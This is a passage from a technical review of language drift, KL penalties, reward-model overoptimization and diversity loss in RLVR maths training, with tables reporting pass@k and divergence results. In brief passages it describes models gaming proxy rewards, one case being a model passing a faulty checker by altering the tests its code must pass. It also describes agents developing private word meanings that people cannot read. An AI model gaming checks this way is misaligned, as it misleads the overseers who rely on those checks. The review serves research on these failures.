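The language-model term mainly repaired grammar. When a reference translation contained a determiner such as "the", the agent trained on the game reward alone produced it 57 percent of the time, and adding the term raised this to 72 percent. The rate for nouns rose only from 38 to 39 percent, and the rate for adjectives fell from 32 to 21 percent. With the term, the agent also learned to add quotation marks, which are common in the text used to train language models but rare in captions. Adding grounding as well raised the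 rates to 43 percent for nouns and 33 percent for adjectives.

Some words changed meaning. In one run, the first agent used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 development examples whose reference contained "child". No training example linked the two words, but the second agent had learned to translate "punk" as the German word for "child". Lee and colleagues saw such swaps less often with the language-model term and found none when they also added grounding.

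The language-model score also misranked two of the systems. Messages from the agent trained with only the language-model term were slightly more probable than those from the agent trained with both additions, but they were further from the reference English. This weakness is predictable when a score is also part of the reward.

Rewarding probability under a language model differs from penalising KL divergence from it. Log perplexity is entropy plus KL, so a reward for low perplexity pushes both down, while a KL penalty leaves the model free to vary its wording. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) compared the two in a later translation game. The KL version did worse than the unpenalised baseline on both the task and the language, which the paper attributes mainly to the pressure towards higher entropy. A version without the entropy term, similar to the reward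 used by Lee and colleagues, beat the baseline on both but still drifted more than the paper's own method.

### True captions with private meanings

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, distinguished structural, semantic and pragmatic drift. In their game, a speaker saw two cartoon scenes and described one, and a listener had to pick the right scene from the description. Both received a reward if the listener chose correctly. The speaker and listener usually learned together, and people later took the listener's place to test whether the messages still worked as English.

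Structural drift is a loss of fluency or grammar. Lazaridou and colleagues measured it by the log-probability of a message under a language model that didn't see the image. Messages from the original captioning model averaged −8.63. After fine-tuning on the game reward, the average fell to −442 and messages repeated the word "camping". Adding a KL penalty kept the average at −11.75. The repetition was easy to detect, unlike the low-perplexity loops described earlier.

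Semantic drift means that a message no longer describes the image correctly. It was measured with a captioning model that saw the image, and by the overlap between the message and human captions. One speaker, for instance, chose "the tent is in the tree" for a scene in which the tent was on the ground. A language model without the image has little basis for giving that sentence a low probability. Perplexity under the starting model has an advantage over such a scorer because the starting model also sees the prompt. In the translation game, a scorer given the French word for "child" would probably have assigned "punk" a low probability.

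Pragmatic drift is a gap between how the trained listener interprets a message and how a person does. Lazaridou and colleagues estimated it by subtracting human accuracy from the trained listener's accuracy. The gap was largest for a speaker that learned its own code from scratch. On difficult pairs, the trained listener chose correctly 98 percent of the time, while people chose correctly 50 percent of the time, no better than chance.

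To test whether pragmatic drift could occur without the other two, they restricted the speaker to human-written captions of the correct image. Training could change only which caption it chose, so every message was fluent and true. When they trained only the part that chose captions, the artificial listener scored 88 percent and people scored 92. When training could also change how both agents processed images, the listener's score rose to 96 percent and people's fell to 88.

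In one test, the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. People had to guess which scene was meant, but the artificial listener picked the right one. The two agents might have come to use the sentence for a yellow hat, or for something unrelated, such as the darkness of the image. The drop in human accuracy was modest, at roughly two standard errors if it rested on about 400 judgements per speaker, as the main comparison did. The hat example still shows the limit of scoring text by its probability. A language model can detect odd wording, and one that sees the input can detect some false descriptions, but "Mike has a hat" is a normal, accurate caption whatever the agents use it to mean.

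### From language-model scores to KL penalties

The KL penalty entered language-model training by a separate route. *Sequence Tutor* (2016) took a method from control theory in which an agent maximises reward while staying close to an earlier policy, and used a pretrained sequence model as that policy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to GPT-2. It trained a reward model on people's choices between pieces of text, then subtracted a KL penalty from that model's score.

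The penalty rewarded variety and kept the text within the range where the reward model was reliable. In tasks where people judged only the style of a continuation, it was also meant to keep the text coherent and on topic. In a test that rewarded positive sentiment, Ziegler and colleagues found that letting the model move further from its starting point raised the reward but made the writing less natural.

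In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) kept the penalty when they trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using the supervised model as the reference. They said it stopped the model from collapsing onto a single kind of output and kept its summaries similar to those the reward model had seen. The second reason applies only when the reward is a learned model, which can misjudge unfamiliar text.

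### True and proxy reward plotted against KL

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a model moves away from its starting point under such a reward. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of responses. They then trained a language model against a proxy, with no KL penalty in most runs, and scored its outputs separately with the gold model.

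The proxy score kept rising with KL from the starting model, but the gold score rose and then fell. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$, the gold score under reinforcement learning fitted

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The curve peaks at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting value at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL. Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, which moved the peak further out. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to text unlike anything in the proxy's training data, on which the proxy's scores stopped tracking the gold model's. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

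The peak is not a general safety limit on KL. Gao and colleagues also tried best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Its KL is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so choosing from 1,000 responses gives a KL of only about 6 nats. Reinforcement learning reached a far higher KL for a similar amount of optimisation. They point out that a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter behaviour, while some other changes raise KL without affecting either reward. A change of style that leaves answers equally good is one of these other changes.

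In their KL penalty tests, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, whatever the penalty's strength. The penalty therefore acted much like stopping training early, although they caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

The gold scores come from a model, so the curve may not match human judgements exactly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fitted results from methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4 as the judge. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better supported than the exact formula. The effect of the amount of preference data is also unsettled. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 experiments varied this amount without identifying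 an explicit law.

### When a check replaces the reward model

RLVR with a sound checker has no learned reward model that could wrongly give unusual text a high score. This removes the main cause of the falling gold curve and one of the original reasons for a KL penalty, so accuracy need not peak and then fall as KL grows. With a faulty checker, a model can still earn reward without succeeding at the task, for example by altering the tests its code has to pass.

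The summarisation experiment is closer to RLVR in one respect, because its reward, ROUGE, is a fixed formula with no learned judgement. Training on ROUGE still damaged the writing, even though ROUGE compares the whole summary with human text. A final-answer check makes no such comparison, so it leaves more room for the kind of drift now reported in small models trained on unfamiliar maths problems.

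RLVR usually has no second agent to develop a private code with, but the model reads its own chain of thought when producing the answer. Training could therefore change how it uses a word and how it responds to that word together, much as the translators did with "punk". Sullivan and Koller argue that if a model regularly reaches right answers from reasoning that is wrong as ordinary English, the reasoning must have changed its meaning. Alternatively, the answer may not depend on the written reasoning at all. Measuring perplexity can't show which explanation is right, but editing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes would help.

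## Maths training that makes outputs more probable and less varied

Two studies of RLVR on maths problems found that the models' outputs had lower perplexity under the starting model after training. Both also found that the trained models solved more problems than the starting models in one attempt, but often fewer in hundreds of attempts.

### Perplexity during training

In the small test described earlier, Yue and colleagues used a Qwen2.5-7B base model to measure the perplexity of its own responses to two competition problems and those of its RLVR-trained version. The training had rewarded only correct answers, not format. The trained model's responses fell in the lower part of the base model's own perplexity range, so they resembled the responses that were most predictable to the base model.

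Each model gave 32 responses, 16 to each of two problems. Responses to one problem are weak evidence about other problems, so for most purposes this is a sample of two. The trained model might have used a rare method on a third problem, which could have changed the results.

*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* tracked the perplexity of responses under the base model during GRPO training and found that it fell on all four benchmarks measured: the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examinations (AIME), Math500 and Minerva. The paper sampled 16 responses per problem for these measurements. It trained the 1.5-billion- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math base models and the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 500 steps on about 40,000 maths problems, without a KL penalty.

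Some of that fall may only reflect the model learning the expected answer format. The reward was 1 for a correct boxed answer, −0.5 for a wrong boxed answer and −1 for anything else, so even a wrong answer scored higher in a box than a correct one outside it.

### Fewer problems solved in many attempts

Both studies measured variety with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Suppose a model solves one problem 30 percent of the time and another 2 percent of the time, and training changes these rates to 95 percent and 0.1 percent. Average pass@1 rises from 16 percent to about 48 percent. With 256 attempts, the original model would almost certainly solve both problems, but the trained model would have only a 23 percent chance of solving the second, so average pass@256 falls from nearly 100 percent to 61 percent.

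This training helps someone who asks the model once. The loss of variety matters to people who sample many answers and use a checker to pick out a correct one. It also matters for further RLVR, which can't reinforce a solution the model never produces.

To estimate pass@k, researchers draw $n$ responses to each problem, count the $c$ correct ones and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}\right].$$

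The fraction is the chance that $k$ responses picked from the $n$ are all wrong. Yue and colleagues set $n$ to the largest $k$ they plotted, so at that $k$ a problem counts as solved if just one of its hundreds of responses is correct.

In their main training run, they applied GRPO to the Qwen2.5-7B base model using 2,000 competition problems, and kept 821 similar problems for testing.

| Training step | Training pass@1 | Training pass@256 | Test pass@1 | Test pass@256 |
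|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Yue and colleagues emphasise that pass@256 fell as training accuracy rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, but that comparison begins at step 150. By then, the model had already gained about 15 points of pass@1 on the test problems and lost less than one point of pass@256. Over the next 300 steps, test pass@1 rose only 3.2 points, while test pass@256 fell 4.4 points. Most of the loss therefore came while the model was mainly improving on problems it had already trained on.

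Results from other training algorithms also suggest that training does not always cause this loss. Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms on the same data, using the step-150 model for GRPO. Three of them matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on the test problems, and all six exceeded it on MATH500, a separate set of easier problems. In their wider comparison of released models, however, the base models overtook the trained ones on every maths benchmark as $k$ grew. A 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version on Minerva at $k=128$.

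*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* reports similar results. Single-attempt accuracy rose for all three of its models on all four benchmarks. The next table shows the results with many attempts, about a thousand for the two AIME benchmarks and 256 for the other two.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 75.9 → 67.8 | 81.8 → 84.8 | 53.7 → 49.3 |
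| AIME 2025 | 67.8 → 64.1 | 67.6 → 58.6 | 48.2 → 25.3 |
| Math500 | 95.6 → 95.0 | 96.0 → 92.8 | 91.4 → 88.2 |
| Minerva | 70.7 → 65.1 | 66.9 → 60.7 | 49.3 → 50.7 |

Ten of the twelve scores fell. The largest drop, for Llama on AIME 2025, is also the hardest to interpret. Before training, Llama solved 0.32 percent of the problems in a single attempt and 48.2 percent in about a thousand. After training, the second figure fell to 25.3 percent. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve 64 percent of the problems in 1,024 attempts. The drop may therefore mean only that the trained model makes a narrower range of wrong guesses.

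Yue and colleagues checked whether the correct answers were lucky guesses. They removed the AIME 2024 problems that the base model could occasionally answer without writing any reasoning, and the same pattern held on the remaining 18. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest of these, where fewer than one attempt in 20 succeeded. Leaving out one ambiguous case, the base model produced at least one sound chain of thought for five of six problems, and the trained model did so for four of six. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model did so for 24 of 25 and the trained model for 23 of 25. So the base model's rare successes were not mostly luck, at least on the few dozen problems checked.

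*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen et al., 2026) disputes the general conclusion. Its measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a solution as correct only if both the reasoning and the final answer are right. By this measure, the paper finds that RLVR can extend the range of problems a model solves in both maths and code. Stricter marking should lower scores more for whichever model relies more on lucky guesses, so an RLVR model can score below its base model on ordinary pass@k but above it on CoT-Pass@K.

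Yue and colleagues compared which problems each model solved at least once. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. They made the same comparison on a batch of about 50 coding problems, where a wrong program can rarely pass every test by chance. The starting model, which here was instruction-tuned, solved 23 and the trained model solved 20. The trained model failed on four problems that the starting model had solved, and solved one that the starting model had not.

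### How learning one solution suppresses others

*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* traces the loss to two mechanisms. One is negative interference, in which an update that helps with one problem makes correct solutions to another less likely. If the model trains on response $y$ to problem $x$, the change in the log-probability of a response $y'$ to a different problem $x'$ is approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y'\mid x') \approx \eta\, A(x,y)\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\top}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y'\mid x').$$

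Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A$ is the advantage. The product of the two gradients is positive if the same parameter changes make both responses more likely. If it is negative, reinforcing a correct solution to the first problem lowers the probability of the solution to the second.

Computing that product for many pairs of responses would take too much computation, so the paper measured its effects. Before training, it sampled four responses from the base model to each training problem. During training, it checked how each update changed the probability of these saved responses. On average, updates lowered the probability of the correct ones, and did so more strongly as the run went on. Each update also caused larger changes, in either direction, to the probability of responses outside its own batch. The clipping rule did little to prevent this. Clipping violations became steadily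 more common on the saved responses, even though their frequency on the batch being trained stayed about the same.

Average pass@256 across the benchmarks fell below the base model's after about 300 steps. The paper also compared pairs of checkpoints and found that pass@128 fell further when interference was stronger. This correlation is limited evidence that interference caused the drop, because both measures change when the model loses earlier correct solutions. Losing a solution is also harmless if the model now solves the same problem another way.

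The paper calls the second mechanism winner-take-all. A model trained on its own samples reinforces most strongly the solutions it already writes most often. Suppose a model uses algebra in 50 percent of its attempts at a problem and geometry in 10 percent, always correctly, and gets the other 40 percent wrong. In a simple model with one adjustable score per option, the gradient of expected reward with respect to a correct option's score is that option's probability times the probability of a wrong answer. That is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for algebra and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 for geometry.

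After five updates with a step size of 1, algebra rises to 80 percent and wrong answers fall to 12 percent. Geometry falls from 10 percent to 8 percent, although it never gives a wrong answer. The ideal solution with a KL penalty, described earlier, would have kept the ratio of algebra to geometry at 5 to 1, but here it is nearly 10 to 1. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* simulated a similar problem with 50 options, two of them correct. When one option started with a much higher probability, reinforcement learning increased it further, while supervised training on both correct options made them equally likely.

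Hard problems are at a further disadvantage. If a model succeeds on 1 percent of attempts and writes eight responses, all eight are wrong 92 percent of the time. If the reward depends only on correctness, the model then learns nothing from those responses. The paper's reward also favoured boxed answers, so they could still produce an update, but only towards better formatting.

The paper also compared the 64 problems on Math500 and Minerva whose accuracy had improved most with the 64 whose accuracy had declined most. Correct solutions to the improved problems already had low perplexity before training, lower than that of correct solutions to the declining problems. The pattern was the same on AIME, but with only three problems in each group.

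### From Python to prose

Before RLVR, the Qwen2.5-Math models solved some problems by writing Python code and others in ordinary prose. Training also moved them almost entirely to prose, which was more accurate on the training problems. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* estimated the accuracy of each style from 144 responses per problem, counting any response that contained the word "python" as code.

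The switch from code to prose suited AIME and Math500, where prose had also been more accurate from the start. On Minerva, code had been more accurate, and the paper attributes the loss of coverage there to the switch. Single-attempt accuracy on Minerva still rose, from 16.8 to 24.0 percent for the smaller Qwen model and from 11.6 to 29.4 percent for the larger one. The switch could have reduced accuracy while other improvements more than made up for it, but no run in the experiment kept the code style, so the size of any reduction is unknown.

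This is the most direct link between style drift and harm in the two studies, but the harm did not show up as a rise in perplexity under the base model. Perplexity fell on Minerva during training, as it did on the other benchmarks. The base model already often wrote in prose, so using prose everywhere did not make the outputs improbable under that model.

### Attempts to keep the lost solutions

Yue and colleagues tested a KL penalty, which might be expected to preserve variety, with a coefficient of 0.001. Pass@128 was much lower than without the penalty, while pass@1 was about the same.

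The size of the penalty helps explain why it failed to protect rare solutions. Suppose a model stops using a solution it once wrote 2 percent of the time and spreads that probability proportionally over everything else. The KL divergence is only 0.02 nats, so with a coefficient of 0.001 the penalty is 0.00002, against a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The penalty's small size doesn't explain why coverage was worse with it than without it. Perhaps the penalty discouraged solutions that were unlikely under the base model, which the model needed to explore. Yue and colleagues tested only one coefficient, so the result doesn't show that KL penalties generally reduce coverage. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* also argues that the usual penalty can't prevent the loss of coverage, but its runs did not include a penalty.

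Raising the sampling temperature recovers only part of the variety lost in training. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. The trained model had evidently lost particular solutions that more random sampling did not recover.

Increasing the number of responses per problem during training from 8 to 32 also raised pass@128. However, the 32-response run stopped after 220 steps because of the compute it required. Coverage falls as training continues, so the shorter run may account for some of the improvement.

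The remedy in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* changes both the training problems and the penalty. The model trains only on problems it gets wrong when it always chooses the most probable next token. The penalty reverses the order of the KL divergence, which makes it more sensitive to lost solutions. In practice, this means continuing SFT on the base model's own solutions. With many attempts, the resulting models beat plain GRPO in all twelve comparisons and the base model in nine. Their single-attempt accuracy was close to GRPO's. Because the method combines both changes, these results don't show how much each contributed.

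Clipping limits also affect variety. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* found that the limit on increases in probability lowers entropy, while the limit on decreases raises it. Adjusting the two limits prevented the usual collapse of entropy in maths RLVR without reducing performance, so the loss of variety comes partly from common training settings.

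### The same run scored in the opposite direction

Solution methods lost in training are easier to detect when the trained model scores the starting model's solutions than when the starting model scores the trained model's. If training has replaced geometry with algebra, the starting model still assigns ordinary probability to the new algebraic solutions, but the trained model assigns low probability to the geometric ones among the old solutions.

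In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, the base model's solutions became less probable under the trained model, whether they were right or wrong. Training is meant to make wrong solutions less likely, but the drop for correct ones is a potential drawback. The paper reports that the correct solutions were even less probable under the trained model than the base model's solutions as a whole.

Even in this direction, a serious loss of ability can change perplexity very little. In the earlier example, the chance of solving the harder problem fell from 2 percent to 0.1 percent. If each 500-token solution became 20 times less likely, its total log-probability would fall by 3.0 nats, or 0.006 nats per token. Perplexity on those solutions would rise by only 0.6 percent, but the chance of solving the problem in 256 attempts would drop from 99 percent to 23 percent.

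Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, trained two instruction-tuned models with 3 billion parameters each. They measured the perplexity each model gave to the dataset's short reference answer after writing its own chain of thought. They compared the usual reward for correct answers with a reward equal to the log-probability of the reference answer, and also ran SFT on the answers alone, with no chain of thought.

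| Model and dataset | Starting model | Reward for correct answers | Log-probability reward | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 67.3 | 13.9 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Qwen, MATH | 8.9 | 8.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 137.3 | 16.9 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 13.1 | 34.9 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

Kwiatkowski and colleagues describe the perplexity of the models trained only for success as extremely poor, and it was far worse than after SFT. But compared with the starting models, perplexity improved greatly in both Llama runs and changed little for Qwen on MATH. It got clearly worse only for Qwen on DeepScaleR, where accuracy, measured with the model always choosing the most probable token, rose from 14.0 to 38.3 percent.

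Rewarding correct answers does little to discourage confident errors. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on nine problems and one in a million on a tenth. Its expected accuracy is 89 percent, and its perplexity on the right answers is 4.0. A second model gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 on the first nine problems and 0.05 on the tenth. Its expected accuracy is only 64 percent, but its perplexity is also lower, at 1.9. Raising the first model's probability on the tenth problem from one in a million to 0.01 would barely raise its expected reward, but would lower its perplexity to 1.6.

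The log-probability reward discourages such errors, but the resulting models spread probability over more answers. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues sampled answers at temperature 1, the Qwen model trained this way on DeepScaleR was right 25.8 percent of the time, compared with 38.6 percent for the one trained for success. Poor perplexity on reference answers is therefore a sign of overconfidence. It is weak evidence of any change in the style of the reasoning, because the score covers only the few tokens of the answer.

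### Low perplexity and new reasoning

Yue and colleagues concluded from their perplexity test that the base model's distribution already contained the trained model's reasoning paths. They took this, together with the pass@k results, as evidence that current RLVR adds no fundamentally new reasoning. The perplexity test is much weaker evidence for that conclusion than the lists of solved problems.

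Almost every text is literally "in" a language model's distribution, because the model gives it some probability above zero. The more useful question is whether the base model would produce a correct solution in a realistic number of attempts. Yue and colleagues recognise this in their discussion of pass@k, where they note that even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution. Their perplexity test has no comparable limit on attempts.

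Average token probability is also a poor measure of how probable a whole solution is. A 500-token solution with an average surprise of 0.1 nats per token has a perplexity of only 1.105, but the chance of sampling exactly that text is about 2 in 10²². The base model may still solve the problem often, because many other texts express the same idea. Its success rate depends on the combined probability of all correct solutions, which can't be calculated from the perplexity of one of them.

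A solution can also have low perplexity even if the base model would almost never find it. Suppose one token in the same 500-token solution is a decisive step, such as choosing an unusual substitution, and the base model takes that step once in 10,000 attempts. Perplexity rises from 1.105 to only 1.125. With three such steps, it is 1.167, although the base model would take all three only once in a trillion attempts. The routine algebra around the steps keeps the average low. A trained model that had learned to take these steps reliably would have gained a useful ability, and its outputs could still fall in the lower part of the base model's perplexity range.

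The test also pooled all of each model's responses, right and wrong. A fluent wrong solution tends to have low perplexity and is no evidence about where the correct reasoning came from. To test the claim more directly, a researcher could take only correct solutions to problems the base model rarely solves, then look for individual steps that the base model gave very low probabilities.

The coverage results are better evidence because they count what the base model produced. On AIME 2024, it solved every problem that its trained version solved. Yue and colleagues also show correct solutions to the hardest questions, selected from 2,048 of the base model's samples. In one, the model gets a negative number of residents, rejects that result and starts again, then reaches another contradiction and tries a different approach. Self-correction was therefore already possible before RLVR. But an ability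 that is "already there" can take many samples to find, so making such solutions common is a real gain for anyone who can't draw 2,048.

RLVR may still be able to produce new solutions, even though these experiments found none. In slides for a later conference talk, Yue and colleagues limit their claim to current open-source RLVR and call the discovery of new strategies an open challenge, though they report the same pattern for Magistral Medium, a stronger model trained purely with RLVR and released in June 2025. But when a base model already solves two thirds of the training problems within 256 attempts, RLVR can reinforce many existing solutions without finding new ones. Problems that the starting model almost never solves are a harder test, and some small models trained on unfamiliar maths have produced behaviour that their starting models did not show.

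## Token-by-token comparisons of models before and after training

A few large changes can have little effect on the perplexity of a long response. Suppose a trained model writes 1,000 tokens, and 20 of them are each 3 nats (about 20 times) less likely under the starting model than the tokens the starting model would normally have written there. Total surprise rises by 60 nats, but the average per token rises by only 0.06 nats. Perplexity therefore rises by about 6 percent, for example from 1.49 to 1.58.

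Very different changes can produce the same 6 percent. The table shows how much surprise rises for the median token, the token at the 99th percentile and the most affected token.

| Change in a 1,000-token response | Median | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 decisive choices, 3 nats each | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 odd words, 10 nats each | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| A slight shift in every token, 0.06 nats each | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

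The average can also stay the same when individual tokens change, because increases and decreases in their predictability can cancel out. If the model that made the 20 decisive choices also wrote 200 routine tokens that were each 0.3 nats more predictable, its perplexity would not change.

### Comparing predictions at each position

To find such changes, researchers give both models the same text and compare their predictions at every position. Separately sampled responses soon diverge, so their tokens can't be usefully compared position by position. Comparing the probabilities the models assign to each token in the text gives the log-ratios used earlier to estimate KL. Comparing the full next-token distributions also shows how the probabilities of alternative tokens changed.

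Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, compared distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ with average $m = \tfrac12(p+q)$, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(p, q) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, m).$$

Unlike KL divergence, Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same whichever model comes first, and it can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69. If training changes the probabilities of "so", "therefore" and "hence" from 50, 30 and 20 percent to 90, 7 and 3 percent, the divergence is about 0.10. Meng and colleagues used 0.1 as their threshold for high divergence.

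The researchers mainly used the Qwen2.5-32B base model as their starting point. They compared it with a version trained by DAPO, which limits increases in probability less tightly than usual, and with SimpleRL, a more tightly constrained version trained by GRPO. Each trained model wrote 32 responses to every AIME problem from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers compared its predictions with the base model's at each token of those responses.

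On AIME 2024, the models before and after training made nearly identical predictions at more than 83 percent of positions for DAPO and more than 98 percent for SimpleRL. The average divergence was highest near the start of a response and rose slightly again near the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. Individual responses also had large changes scattered through the middle. The word at a position did not reliably show whether the prediction had changed. "The" was among the most common tokens at high-divergence positions, but the models agreed at most positions where it occurred.

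The exact percentages depend on how Meng and colleagues sampled. They used a top-p of 0.7 and applied the same cut-off before comparing distributions. If both models give the token "12" a probability above 0.7, the cut-off leaves only "12" in each distribution, so the divergence is zero even if one model gave it 0.75 and the other 0.99. Changes were still sparse when they used estimates of the full distributions, so the cut-off doesn't explain the main result.

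An SFT version of the same base model changed at many more positions. But it was trained on reasoning distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so some of the difference may come from imitating that model's writing rather than from SFT itself.

### How often training favours an unlikely token

Where the divergence exceeded 0.1, the trained model's most probable token usually also ranked high in the base model. About 30 percent of the time, it was already the base model's most probable token, and training had only changed its probability. It was among the base model's top three tokens more than 80 percent of the time for DAPO and more than 90 percent for SimpleRL.

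The base model assigned a probability below 0.01 to only about 5 percent of DAPO's top choices at these positions, and to almost none of SimpleRL's. At most 17 percent of DAPO's positions could be above the threshold, so its low-probability choices occurred at fewer than 9 positions in 1,000. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that these choices could still matter for accuracy.

### Swapping tokens between the models

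To test whether the changed positions accounted for the gain in accuracy, Meng and colleagues had one model write a response and let the other choose the next token wherever their predictions differed by more than a threshold, which ranged from 0.03 to 0.1. The table gives the average number of tokens that actually changed per response, their share of the response, and accuracy in percent before and after the swaps.

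| Training and test | Trained model's choices in base model's text | Base model's choices in trained model's text |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | 38 tokens (3.9%): 8.2 → above 25 | 29 tokens (5.0%): 25.5 → below 8.3 |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | 280 tokens (7.8%): 8.2 → above 44 | 173 tokens (10.1%): 44.8 → below 8.5 |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | 13 tokens (1.5%): 5.3 → above 14 | 31 tokens (4.7%): 12.7 → below 4 |
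| DAPO, AIME 2025 | 230 tokens (6.5%): 5.0 → above 33 | 181 tokens (9.9%): 32.0 → below 4.5 |

Swapping a few dozen tokens was enough to add or remove SimpleRL's whole accuracy gain, and DAPO's larger gain took a few hundred. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps increased, so the gain did not depend on a single token.

Part of this result is built into the method. A mixture that follows the trained model wherever the two models disagree will resemble the trained model. For a version of the rule that swaps whenever KL exceeds $\varepsilon$, the paper proves that

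$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{mixture} \,\|\, \text{swapped-in model}) \le \varepsilon\, \mathbb{E}[N_0],$$

where $N_0$ is the number of positions without a swap. With $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and 950 such positions, the limit is 28.5 nats, which is too loose to guarantee similar accuracy. The experiment was therefore needed to show that the remaining small differences hardly mattered.

This result doesn't show that the base model could have reached this accuracy alone, because the procedure uses the trained model at every position to decide where to swap tokens, and that information comes from training.

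Many of the swapped tokens would have looked interchangeable to a human reader. This makes style harder to separate from reasoning, because a different connecting word can lead the model into a different argument. But each response contained many swaps, so the damage may have come entirely from a few that did not look interchangeable. Testing whether the interchangeable-looking swaps had any effect would require making only those swaps.

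### Solutions lost at the first step

In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) studied Countdown, a puzzle in which a model has to combine a set of numbers, using each once, to reach a target. Given 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, both 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 and 4 × 9 − 7 − 5 work. A program can list every solution, so researchers can see which ones a model has stopped producing. Zhou and Li grouped solutions by their first number and operator, so both of these belong to the "4 ×" group.

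The study examined two training runs. One applied PPO, an older algorithm on which GRPO is based, to the Qwen2.5-3B base model, and the other applied GRPO to the instruction-tuned version. The study measured the model's surprise on valid solutions written by the program at an early and a late checkpoint of each run.

| Run | Checkpoints | Rise before the first operator | Rise afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
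| PPO | Steps 25 and 275 | 4.50 nats per token | 0.28 nats per token |
| GRPO | Steps 25 and 450 | 8.08 nats per token | 0.71 nats per token |

The changes before the first operator were 16 and 11 times larger. They show which solutions the model became less likely to start, but they are not changes in perplexity under the starting model, because the trained model scored text that a program had written.

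In the PPO run, coverage (the share of all valid solutions that appeared in 320 samples per problem) rose from 0.097 before training to 0.337 at step 50, then fell by 67 percent to 0.111 at step 275. The untrained model's coverage was low because fewer than 3 percent of its outputs had a valid format. In the GRPO run, coverage fell by 43 percent between steps 25 and 450.

Zhou and Li report that single-attempt accuracy in the PPO run rose from 5.1 percent at step 50 to 28.5 percent at step 275. This is less than a sixfold increase, but they describe it as more than fiftyfold.

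Coverage fell from 0.564 to 0.286 even on the 58 problems that the PPO model solved at both checkpoints, so failures on harder problems don't fully explain the loss.

The model could often complete solutions that it no longer started on its own. At step 275, it reached a valid solution in a chosen group 1.8 percent of the time when it chose its own opening, and 21.2 percent when given an opening such as "Let me try: 4 *". Another 28 groups had appeared at step 50 but not in 320 samples at step 275. When given the openings for these groups, the step 275 model completed them 52.9 percent of the time, about as often as the step 50 model.

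Results on Countdown overstate the importance of openings, because only 6 to 10 tokens of calculation follow them. Zhou and Li again found larger changes before the first complete calculation than after it when they compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model with its SimpleRL version on six standard maths benchmarks. The trained model no longer sampled some of the first calculations that the base model had used. When given those calculations, it reached the right answer 85.0 percent of the time on GSM8K and 71.3 percent on MATH500.

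In one GSM8K problem, the task is to find how many cookies someone baked last year, given this year's total. The base model worked backwards from the total in 10 of its 59 correct responses. The trained model never did so in 64 attempts, and in 53 of them it set up an equation. Both models could solve the problem, so losing the backward method did no obvious harm, but it could matter on a problem where the equation is hard to set up.

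### Reasoning steps that became rarer

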